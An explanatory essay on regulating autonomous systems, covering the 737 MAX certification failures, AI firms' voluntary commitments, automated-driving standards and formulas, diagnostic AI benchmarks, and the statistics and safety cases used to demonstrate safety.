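Aviation has had binding rules and type approval for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

MCAS, a piece of conventional software rather than a neural network, contributed to both crashes. The aircraft's larger engines and their position made it less stable in certain conditions, so Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down automatically in those conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

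*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee after an 18-month investigation, describes intense pressure on Boeing to compete with the Airbus A320neo and extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to schedule. Boeing expected pilots to deal with any malfunction of MCAS, although most of them did not know the system existed. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and called the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and no rule required it to.

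The FAA might have found the problem if it had done more of the checking itself. Under its Organization Designation Authorization scheme, it let Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87 per cent of the certification to Boeing, including the flight controls, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated activation of MCAS and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

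The Department of Transportation's internal auditor, the OIG, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the delegation arrangements did not ensure that the delegated staff were independent enough.

Although the law required approval, Boeing was thus regulating itself for much of the process. A sceptic about regulation can fairly reply that the FAA chose to delegate the work and that, as the House committee found, its managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The case is evidence against both relying on the manufacturer and assuming that a rule works because it is law.

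An independent behavioural test could have revealed the danger of MCAS. An examiner could have fed a simulator one false sensor reading and timed the response of pilots who had never heard of MCAS. But the FAA would have needed to know that MCAS mattered, and Boeing had not classified it as safety-critical. Tests also need protection from interference by the company whose product is being tested. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that even during recertification, after both crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

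The 737 MAX also tests whether reputation keeps companies careful, since few companies had more to lose than Boeing. The affair cost it billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). By comparison, Fierce Sensors reported that in February 2021 the FAA imposed $5.4 million in deferred penalties on Boeing for failing to meet its obligations under a 2015 settlement, and that Boeing paid about $1.2 million to settle two other cases. Those sums were for wider compliance failures, not for the crashes themselves. The prospect of losing billions should be a much stronger deterrent, but it did not deter Boeing in time. The case shows that reputation can fail to keep a company careful even when it has an enormous amount at stake. It does not prove that reputation is useless, because nobody can count the accidents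 that fear of such losses has prevented elsewhere.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

Developers of general-purpose AI models have made many voluntary commitments since 2023. These mostly concern risks other than car crashes and missed tumours, so they are indirect evidence here. But researchers have been able to compare what the companies promised with what they have visibly done.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the US government. These included having people try to provoke dangerous behaviour before release and preventing theft of the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers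 scored every company separately and agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and describing security measures in detail can weaken them. Some high scores also mean little, because companies earned points for marking AI-generated images and sound even if they made no models that produce them. Wang and colleagues see the main fault in the scheme's design, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments. Like the taxi passenger, the public therefore cannot tell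 a careful company from a careless one.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not kept the promise to publish.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 published frameworks against criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria are strict for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and the scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Even so, a company could score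 54 per cent by adopting all the best practices that its peers had already put in writing. Many commitments were also too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Some laws now require developers to publish such frameworks, but outsiders still cannot check a vague commitment just because it has been published.

### Mixed arrangements

Regulators can use a company's knowledge without letting it judge its own product. The FAA tried to do this by delegating certification work to Boeing's engineers, who understood the aircraft better than the agency's staff did, but this left the agency dependent on them to report problems. A 2020 law kept delegation and allowed larger penalties for manufacturers that put undue pressure on the delegated staff. That makes it safer for engineers to report problems, but the FAA still needs enough experts of its own to understand what they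 report.

Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary permit for test cars in July 2018, with the Tempe crash in mind. Developers applied by confirming that they met 12 safety criteria and submitting their own plan for managing risk, which state officials reviewed. Officials could refuse the permit. For tests above 25 mph, developers had to put a second person in the front of the car or give a single monitor enhanced training. All six developers testing in the state had obtained a permit by the time of the NTSB investigation, and officials had first asked each of them for more documents or explanation. The state's transport department thought that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval. NHTSA's self-assessment offered no such reward, which may help explain why so few companies submitted one. However, Pennsylvania's scheme had not been tested against an unwilling developer, because one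 that expected a refusal could have run its test cars without applying.

The settlement with Cruise was binding, but it let the company propose its own safety measures, including any benchmarks that would require it to cut back its operations. Cruise had to agree the measures with NHTSA and report every 90 days on its mileage, significant software updates and known traffic violations. It could still change its software quickly, and NHTSA could go to court if it broke the agreement. But the settlement bound only Cruise, so its competitors could still gain by testing less.

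## How can a rule say what an autonomous system must do?

The settlement with Cruise let the company propose its own benchmarks. A rule for the whole industry has to set the benchmarks itself, which is hard because an autonomous system will meet situations that nobody thought to list. Regulators of automated driving have four main options: hold the software to the same traffic laws as people, require it to drive as well as a human, write a formula for a particular manoeuvre, or limit the number of deaths it may cause. Most regulations combine several.

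### Obeying traffic law

A rule can require an automated vehicle to obey traffic law. That law already exists, other road users expect cars to follow it, and a camera can show whether a car ran a red light. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the same of fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles.

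Legislatures wrote traffic laws for people, who are expected to know when to depart from them. The National Science and Technology Council gives the example of a skilled driver who crosses a double yellow line to avoid a crash. This breaks the letter of the law, but few police officers would object. Software needs an explicit instruction for such cases. Under a rule of strict compliance, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. If the rule instead lets the car break the law whenever that is safer, somebody has to define "safer" without traffic law as the standard.

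Regulation 157 deals with the problem by listing the exceptions. A car may move partly into the next lane to get around an obstacle if it cannot make an ordinary lane change and the move does not increase the risk to anyone. It must aim to keep its extra sideways acceleration below 1 metre per second squared, about a tenth of gravity. If it crosses the line by more than a metre, it must also check the next lane for approaching traffic. It may also cross a line in an emergency or to open a path for an ambulance where the law or "common practise by other road users" calls for it. The list is much shorter than a city street would need because the regulation covers only roads where a barrier separates oncoming traffic and where pedestrians and cyclists are banned.

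Traffic law also leaves out things that no human driver needs to be told. A driver who has just knocked down a pedestrian knows that the pedestrian may be under the car. The Cruise car in San Francisco moved again after the collision, and the EU regulation might not have prevented this. The regulation says that after an accident the system must aim to bring the vehicle to a stable stop. It may not resume normal operation until self-checks or a human operator have confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe state. Self-checks that look only for faults in the vehicle could pass while a person lay underneath it.

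A draft of the UN's global technical regulation on automated driving was stricter, requiring the car to remain stationary unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, objected that the drafters seemed to assume such an agent would always be nearby. The objection is fair for a minor bump on a busy road, but weak when the car has hit a person.

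Besides obeying the law, a car must be designed to handle people who cross away from a crosswalk, which Uber's designers made no provision for. The European Commission includes this case in its table of example events, with "yield, decelerate, stop" as the response.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also opposed a flat duty to obey traffic rules. It argued that American traffic laws come from states and cities and often call for judgement, and that it is impracticable to regulate and codify a different version of the software for every jurisdiction. It accepted that a maker's safety management should support collecting and integrating updated traffic rules. The practical objection is weak, because a regulator can require compliance with local law without codifying each version of the software. Under Regulation 157, for example, the maker fills in a form that shows the countries where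 it has assessed the system against local rules. The legal objection, that traffic laws often call for judgement, is stronger, because federal vehicle standards in the United States have to be objective enough for a maker to certify its own compliance, and a duty to drive with due care is not objective enough for that.

### Driving as well as a careful human

A rule can also refer directly to the human judgement that traffic law depends on. In June 2026, governments meeting at the UN adopted Regulation 185, the first UN regulation for automated driving systems in general (final text in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Automated driving must be at least as good as that of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), or "competent and careful" in the full phrase of the UN texts. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles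 to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

The main advantage of this approach is that it covers situations nobody foresaw. A careful driver would slow down for a mattress that has fallen off a lorry, so the system must too. The approach also gives the public a standard they can understand.

The choice of human makes a large difference. Average figures for human driving include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose that such people drive a tenth of all miles but cause half of all deaths, and that the overall rate is one death per 100 million miles. The other drivers then cause about 0.56 deaths per 100 million miles. A system that causes 0.9 beats the average by 10 per cent, yet it is about 60 per cent more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. (The split is invented.)

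Regulation 157 defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The European Commission's regulation instead compares the system with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services", which sounds more like average driving. But the Commission tells makers to take data on competent and careful drivers into account when they set their own targets.

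The competent and careful driver is a hard standard to test against, because nobody can measure one in a laboratory. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the comparison was a sound general concept but insufficient "without objective evaluation criteria". On the same day, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation made nearly the same complaint, that the draft did not define the human baseline or how a maker should demonstrate that its system was equivalent. The Alliance preferred measurable targets for particular scenarios. Consumer groups and car makers rarely want the same thing from a safety rule, so their agreement is good evidence that the phrase is too vague to use alone.

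The UN has so far left the method to the makers. A proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a general concept. Under it, makers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, with allowance for national differences. A maker could use a reference driver, such as a computer model or a set of data on how people drive, or a behaviour-based approach, which looks at whether the system does what a careful driver does. It could also combine the two, and "no single approach is presumed better". The guidance was still a draft in December 2026. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026), governments may adopt it in March 2027.

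This freedom fits the rest of the scheme. According to a session report reproduced in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the new regulations rely more on makers' safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley's commentary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), likewise calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global text. China's representative said her country was preparing a national regulation with more detailed provisions.

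A shuttle on a campus and a lorry on a motorway need different benchmarks, which is a good reason not to impose one method. But a maker that defines the careful driver its system is compared with can choose one the system can beat, and an authority short of specialists will find it hard to object. A comparator chosen this way is closer to a general duty than to a numerical behavioural standard.

### Writing a formula

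Engineers like formulas because a car either meets them or does not. The best-known one for automated driving belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. It gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

- d is the gap in metres.
- v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front, both in metres per second.
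- ρ (rho) is the response time of the car behind, in seconds.
- a is the most that the car behind might accelerate during that time, in m/s².
- b is the braking that the car behind will then achieve at the least, in m/s².
- B is the hardest that the car in front could brake, in m/s².

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels in the ρ seconds before it reacts, during which it speeds up. The third term is the distance it then needs to stop, braking at only b. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

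For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the gap is 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres. With a response time of one second, the gap grows to about 78 metres.

The assumption about braking matters even more. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² or more instead of 4, which is still less than the American brake standard requires on a dry test track, the distance falls from 58 metres to 30. Each answer is correct given its assumptions. A regulator that adopted the formula but let manufacturers choose the braking rate, b, would leave the distance largely up to them. If it fixed b itself, it would have to choose between a value for dry roads and one for wet roads.

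Regulation 157 sets following distance more simply. Up to 60 km/h, it requires a minimum time gap that rises from 1 second at walking pace to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or 26.7 metres. The Mobileye formula gives about 30 metres at that speed with the first set of numbers above. For higher speeds, the regulation sets no distance of its own and refers to national traffic law.

The regulation does have its own formula for a "cut-in", in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which the cars are closing. The system must avoid a crash if, when the other car's wheel is 30 centimetres over the line,

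time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term reflects braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, the formula does not require the system to avoid the crash, although the system must still try to reduce the danger. The duty also depends on the other car's sideways movement having been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

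#### A careful driver made of numbers

An annex to Regulation 157 is an attempt to combine the formula with the human comparator. It describes two performance models, which simulate drivers meant to be competent and careful. Authorities can use these models as guidance when deciding whether a crash was preventable. The automated system should have avoided any crash that the simulated driver would have avoided.

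Model 1 detects a cut-in when the other car strays more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Model 2 predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the danger. Its equations contain almost the same expression as Mobileye's, with a response time of 0.75 seconds and no allowance for acceleration. If one car is following another in the same lane and both are travelling at 25 metres per second, Model 2 starts to brake gently when the gap falls below about 56 metres.

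*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers' own driving for two years. In each, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event from video, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

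| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s + 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Typical timing against the human drivers | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes in the 38 events | 3 | 0 |

Model 1 crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its delays stay the same however urgent the situation is. Model 2 braked too readily, once for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that Model 1 is not competent and careful, and that Model 2 seems overly careful. A system judged against Model 1 could therefore pass even though it crashes where ordinary people do not. Judging it against Model 2 might require it to avoid crashes that no human could avoid.

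The sample is small, and the comparison makes the humans look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers used only events in which the volunteer avoided a crash and was not distracted. But only three of the 685 cut-in events in the original search were crashes, so leaving them out cannot have changed the result much. The drivers were also younger than American drivers in general, with two-thirds under 35. Careful drivers should have reacted at least as early as these volunteers did, which makes the result for Model 1 look worse.

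Formulas are also limited, like the brake standard, because they assume that the software has the correct position and speed of the other car. A correct formula for when to brake would not have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, because Uber's software never produced a stable prediction of where she was going.

### Setting a limit on deaths

A risk target limits the harm a system may do without specifying how it must drive. In 2022 the European Commission suggested an "indicative" target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. It derived the figure from accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU.

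The EU regulation does not impose this figure. It appears in a footnote to a clause that requires the maker to define its own criteria for acceptable risk. The maker may use other measures, provided it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

How strict an hourly target is also depends on speed. At an average of 30 mph, ten million hours are 300 million miles, so a target of one death per ten million hours is about three times as strict as the American average of one death per 100 million miles. At 10 mph, it would be no stricter than that average. A slow city fleet could therefore meet the target with a rate of deaths per mile that nobody would accept on a faster road. The EU's requirement to compare a system with similar services and situations helps, because it stops a maker from comparing a motorway system, which hardly ever meets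 a pedestrian, with human driving on all roads.

The most famous target is in aviation. Under European and US guidance for airliners, a failure that could destroy the aircraft is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators therefore set an allowance of one accident in ten million hours for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance among them.

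The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to each type of failure separately, and only to failures that someone has classified as catastrophic. It did not protect the passengers of the 737 MAX, because Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical. The car figure covers deaths from all causes, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by misclassifying a failure.

That completeness is the main attraction of a risk target. A death counts whether it came from a missed pedestrian, a software update or a situation that no official had foreseen. But the target does not help an engineer decide what the car should do at a junction. Checking whether a system complies also takes a long time. A thousand cars that each drive 20 hours a day would take 500 days to drive ten million hours, and at the EU's rate they would be expected to kill one person in that time. A regulator that waited for the count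 would find out that a system was dangerous only after people had died, so it has to rely on indirect evidence.

### How safe is safe enough, and who decides?

All four approaches require somebody to choose how much risk is acceptable, and that choice is often made where the public is unlikely to look. The EU leaves it to the maker, subject to the authority's approval. In Regulation 157 it lies in constants such as the 0.75-second delay. Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no source or reason for Model 1's values, and that the published background comes from JAMA, the Japanese car makers' association. The industry may well have had the best data, but the values should still have a published justification, because they affect which deaths count as nobody's fault. If the delay were half a second longer, some crashes that now count as preventable would count as unpreventable.

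McLean recommends that governments state in advance what risk they will accept, which would move this choice to people who answer to voters. Engineers would still have to calculate how many crashes and injuries to expect from a given constant.

The argument for accepting a system as soon as it is slightly safer than people is that waiting for a better one also causes deaths. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and a system that causes 10 per cent fewer deaths per mile could take over a quarter of the driving. It would save 1,000 lives a year. If the regulator waits five more years for a much better system, 5,000 more people will die than if it had accepted the first one.

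The calculation assumes that the system replaces average driving and that the regulator knows it is 10 per cent safer. If the system mostly replaces sober professional taxi drivers, it may save no lives. When the evidence is thin, a system that looks 10 per cent safer may be 10 per cent more dangerous, so it makes sense to require a safety margin.

There are other reasons to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, while a flaw in a program is present in every car that runs that version, which is why Cruise had to recall its whole fleet at once. A system that can watch in every direction and never gets tired can also avoid some crashes that a person cannot. Under Regulation 157's annex, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that are "unpreventable" by human standards. Its general requirements oblige a system to avoid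 a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, so matching a careful human driver is not enough when the system could have done better.

Most Americans favour the stricter view. In a nationally representative survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, Consumer Reports found that 68 per cent wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3 per cent wanted looser ones. As Consumer Reports describes the question, it did not mention that stricter standards might delay a technology that saves lives, so the answers do not show whether people would accept that delay.

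The two sides are easier to reconcile if the standard can rise. A regulator could admit systems that are as safe as a careful driver, with a margin for uncertainty, and raise the requirement as the technology improves. A standard that stayed at the human level for decades would give makers no reason to prevent crashes that only a machine can avoid. The European Commission allows for a rising standard, because it lists the state of the art among the things a maker must consider when setting its target.

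### What an average can hide

An automated system can reduce total deaths and still make the roads more dangerous for some people. Suppose that in a billion miles human drivers kill eight people in cars and two pedestrians, while an automated system kills four people in cars and four pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths have fallen by 20 per cent, but the risk to pedestrians has doubled.

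The EU regulation contains two rules about whom a car may favour. If the system cannot avoid putting somebody's life at risk, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. It also may not treat the lives of people outside the vehicle as less important than those of the people inside. These rules govern choices the software makes in an emergency. They do not address a system that detects children less reliably than adults, because its failure is in detection rather than in how it weighs lives.

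The test conditions can also leave people out. Under the EU regulation, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h, a brisk walk. A child who runs into the road is faster than that, and the system may then switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity if the maker can show that this makes people safer. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the system must cut the vehicle's speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. That could well save a life at 40 km/h, but a car that had been travelling at 60 km/h could still hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h.

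Some of the constants openly divide risk between groups. A bus that brakes hard may throw standing passengers to the floor, so when another vehicle cuts in, the European Commission assumes that a bus carrying them will brake at only 2.4 m/s², instead of the 6 m/s² it assumes for other vehicles. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the bus must avoid the crash only if the time to collision is above 3.63 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds for a car. But for pedestrians and cyclists, the assumption is 6 m/s² even if passengers are standing. The Commission has in effect decided that passengers should risk a fall to protect a person on the road, but not to prevent a collision with another vehicle. That choice seems reasonable, and anyone can dispute it because it is in the text.

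A rule can avoid a misleading average by setting a separate limit for each group, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children. Each limit then rests on fewer events, so it takes longer to see whether a system complies. Tests of detection give faster results. In the Consumer Reports survey, 79 per cent of respondents supported a "vision test" to show that an automated vehicle can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. If such a test used dummies of different sizes, in different clothes and at night, it could reveal a weakness before anybody was hurt.

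### From driving to reading scans

The four approaches don't apply equally well to a diagnostic tool, such as a program that looks for cancer in breast scans. Professional rules help least, because no guideline describes in words how to recognise every tumour, just as no traffic law describes how to recognise a pedestrian. A program can follow the rules on when a radiologist should call a patient back or ask a colleague for a second opinion.

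Comparing a program with humans works better for reading medical scans than for driving. Developers can give the same thousand scans to the program and to a group of radiologists, then check both against biopsies and later diagnoses. A thousand drivers can face the same near-crash only in a simulator. Regulators still have to choose which radiologists to use as the standard, because a program that matches the average radiologist may greatly help a hospital that has none but worsen care in a specialist clinic.

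Formulas are of little use in rules for diagnostic tools, because no equation of motion connects the pixels of a scan to a tumour. But the type of rule that the EU regulation uses for the limits of a vehicle's operating conditions can also apply to these tools. The vehicle must recognise when it is reaching those limits, for example because of fog or failing light, and bring itself to a safe stop. A diagnostic tool could similarly have to decline any scan that is too blurred, or that comes from a type of scanner or patient outside its tested range. This is easier for the tool than for the car, because a radiologist can read the scan instead, while a car has to find somewhere to stop.

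A risk target is possible too, but it needs at least two numbers. Suppose that 10,000 women have scans and 60 of them have cancer. A program that finds 90 per cent of the cancers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy women misses six cancers and causes 497 false alarms. If its makers set it to be more sensitive, it might find 95 per cent and wrongly flag 10 per cent. It would then miss three cancers and cause 994 false alarms. Deciding whether three earlier diagnoses are worth 497 more false alarms, some of which lead to biopsies, is the same kind of judgement as deciding how long a simulated driver may take to brake.

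Averages are misleading here too, because a program could meet both targets overall and still miss most cancers in women with dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see. Even if the program met its targets in every group, limiting its errors would not by itself limit the harm to patients. Unlike a braking system, which acts on its own output, the program only gives advice, and a flagged scan protects the patient only if a doctor takes the flag seriously.

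## How can anyone show that a system meets the standard?

Hospitals keep thousands of old scans whose outcomes doctors already know, so a developer can measure a diagnostic program's error rate fairly easily. But road deaths are so rare that a company can run robot taxis for years without learning whether they kill fewer people than human drivers. Regulators therefore rely partly on indirect evidence, such as simulations, audits and written arguments, and each kind can mislead them.

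### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of causing a death in every mile it drives. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and its chance of getting through n miles is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF)

Statisticians usually ask for 95 per cent confidence. They find the value of F at which a record this clean would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring, and they rule out anything higher. Setting e^(−nF) equal to 0.05 gives nF = 3.0, so after n miles without a death

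F ≤ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below one per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take almost 14 years.

In *Driving to Safety*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation using the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles, or 12.5 years. That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement from 300 million miles to about 470 million. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than people, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. For a 5 per cent improvement, they calculated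 215 billion miles. They concluded that developers cannot prove a car safe by test-driving it before release.

To show that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the same formula requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one system running continuously. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could establish such low failure rates for software. They also rejected extrapolating from how quickly engineers are finding and fixing faults, because this too needs an excessive amount of testing.

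The other approach is to run two separately written programs side by side. If each fails less than once in about 32,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. Eleven years of testing for each program would then be enough. But Butler and Finelli found that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. The assumption looks especially doubtful for neural networks, because two networks trained on similar pictures may well miss the same pedestrian.

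Other specialists in software reliability mostly share this pessimism. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

More common failures are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock's method requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that a system matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to show that it matches the rate of reported crashes. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a reply to them on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes for this reason. He pointed out that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that stop crashes from becoming fatal. That is a good argument for people inside the car, but seat belts and air bags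 don't protect pedestrians. A system could also have fewer minor crashes than human drivers but more of the rare fatal ones.

A diagnostic program is even easier to test. To show that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of cancers, its developer needs it to detect 60 cancers in a row, which is roughly the number in 10,000 screening scans.

### Scenario tests and simulators

Most of those 300 million miles would be uneventful, so testers can save time by staging the dangerous moments. As an invented example, suppose that all deaths happen when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and that a car meets this situation once every million miles. A car that fails in one of every hundred such encounters then causes one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, 300 staged encounters without a failure would be as strong evidence as 300 million miles on the road without a death.

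Staged tests reduce the amount of testing needed only if the testers have thought of every situation that kills people, know how often each one happens and stage it realistically. Nobody can be sure that their list of situations is complete. Uber's designers, for example, left out people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

A simulator can run the same encounter a million times with different speeds, clothing and light, but a million runs without a crash prove only that the car is safe in the simulator. If the real car would crash in 1 per cent of the encounters that the simulated car survives, more simulated runs will not reveal it. To show that the simulator makes this mistake less than 1 per cent of the time, testers need about 300 encounters on a real track that all match its results. They also need to choose those encounters from the whole range of conditions they want to simulate,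 because a simulator that is accurate for a dry afternoon may be wrong about a wet night.

Simulators imitate braking and steering well because the physics is well understood. Low sun in a camera lens, stray radar reflections and people's reactions to the car are harder to imitate. When engineers replay a recorded drive to test new software, the other road users keep to their recorded paths, even if they would have reacted differently to the way the new software drives. Under the EU regulation on automated vehicles, makers that rely on simulation must show that their tools are credible, but an official who checks this needs to understand the simulator as well as the car.

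Simulation can provide further evidence. Researchers at Waymo, a robot-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced a driver who had to respond. The first result is weaker evidence of skill, because software that doesn't speed or drink will rarely start such a crash. The second is better evidence, but it depends on how faithfully Waymo simulated the other cars and what its own sensors would have detected.

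### Process standards and audits

Because nobody can test software enough to prove it extremely reliable, industries with dangerous products also regulate how engineers write it, through management standards that sometimes include detailed technical requirements. For example, the aviation standard DO-178C sorts software by how bad its failure would be. For the most critical software, engineers must trace code back to written requirements and run tests showing that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself.

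Such tests reveal much less about a neural network. The code that runs it contains hardly any decisions because it performs the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a handful of pictures would exercise nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers produced by training. A process standard for learned software therefore has to cover how engineers collected and labelled the training examples and how they measured the result, and there is much less experience of which of these practices prevent accidents.

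Developers can also end up following a process instead of measuring the product. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, makes this point in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He shows that engineers can measure a program's reliability in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that they cannot in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require this measurement, and a company that does only what its standard requires may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

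An outside auditor can check that a company really follows its process. Waymo's remote assistance staff, for example, give information to cars in unusual situations, and Waymo states that an independent audit found the programme in line with the industry's best practices. That finding does not establish how often a remote assistant's advice leads to a crash. An auditor also depends on what the company discloses, as the FAA did with Boeing, and the company often pays the auditor.

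### The safety case

A safety case brings the other kinds of evidence together into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument breaks a broad claim, such as that a robot taxi poses no unreasonable risk in Phoenix, into smaller and smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test.

Suppose one of the smaller claims is that a robot taxi travelling at 25 mph on a dry street will stop before it hits any pedestrian who comes into view at least 15 metres ahead. The company argues that the software applies the brakes within 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 3.4 metres, and that the brakes then slow the car at 6 m/s², which takes another 10.4 metres. The total is 13.8 metres, so the car stops with about a metre to spare.

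An ordinary brake test supports the second half of the argument. To show that the software reacts within 0.3 seconds, the company offers 300 track trials in which a dummy stepped out, and the software reacted in time in all 300. By the 3/n rule, the software reacts late in at most 1 per cent of such encounters.

A reviewer then offers the rebuttal that every dummy was the size of an adult, and the software may take longer to recognise a child. If it takes 0.5 seconds, the car needs 16 metres to stop and the claim is false. The company can repeat the trials with smaller dummies or make the car drive more slowly past parked cars. It can also restrict the claim to adults, but then it needs a different argument that the car is safe to drive where there are children. The rebuttal and the answer stay in the document, so a later reviewer can judge whether the answer was good enough.

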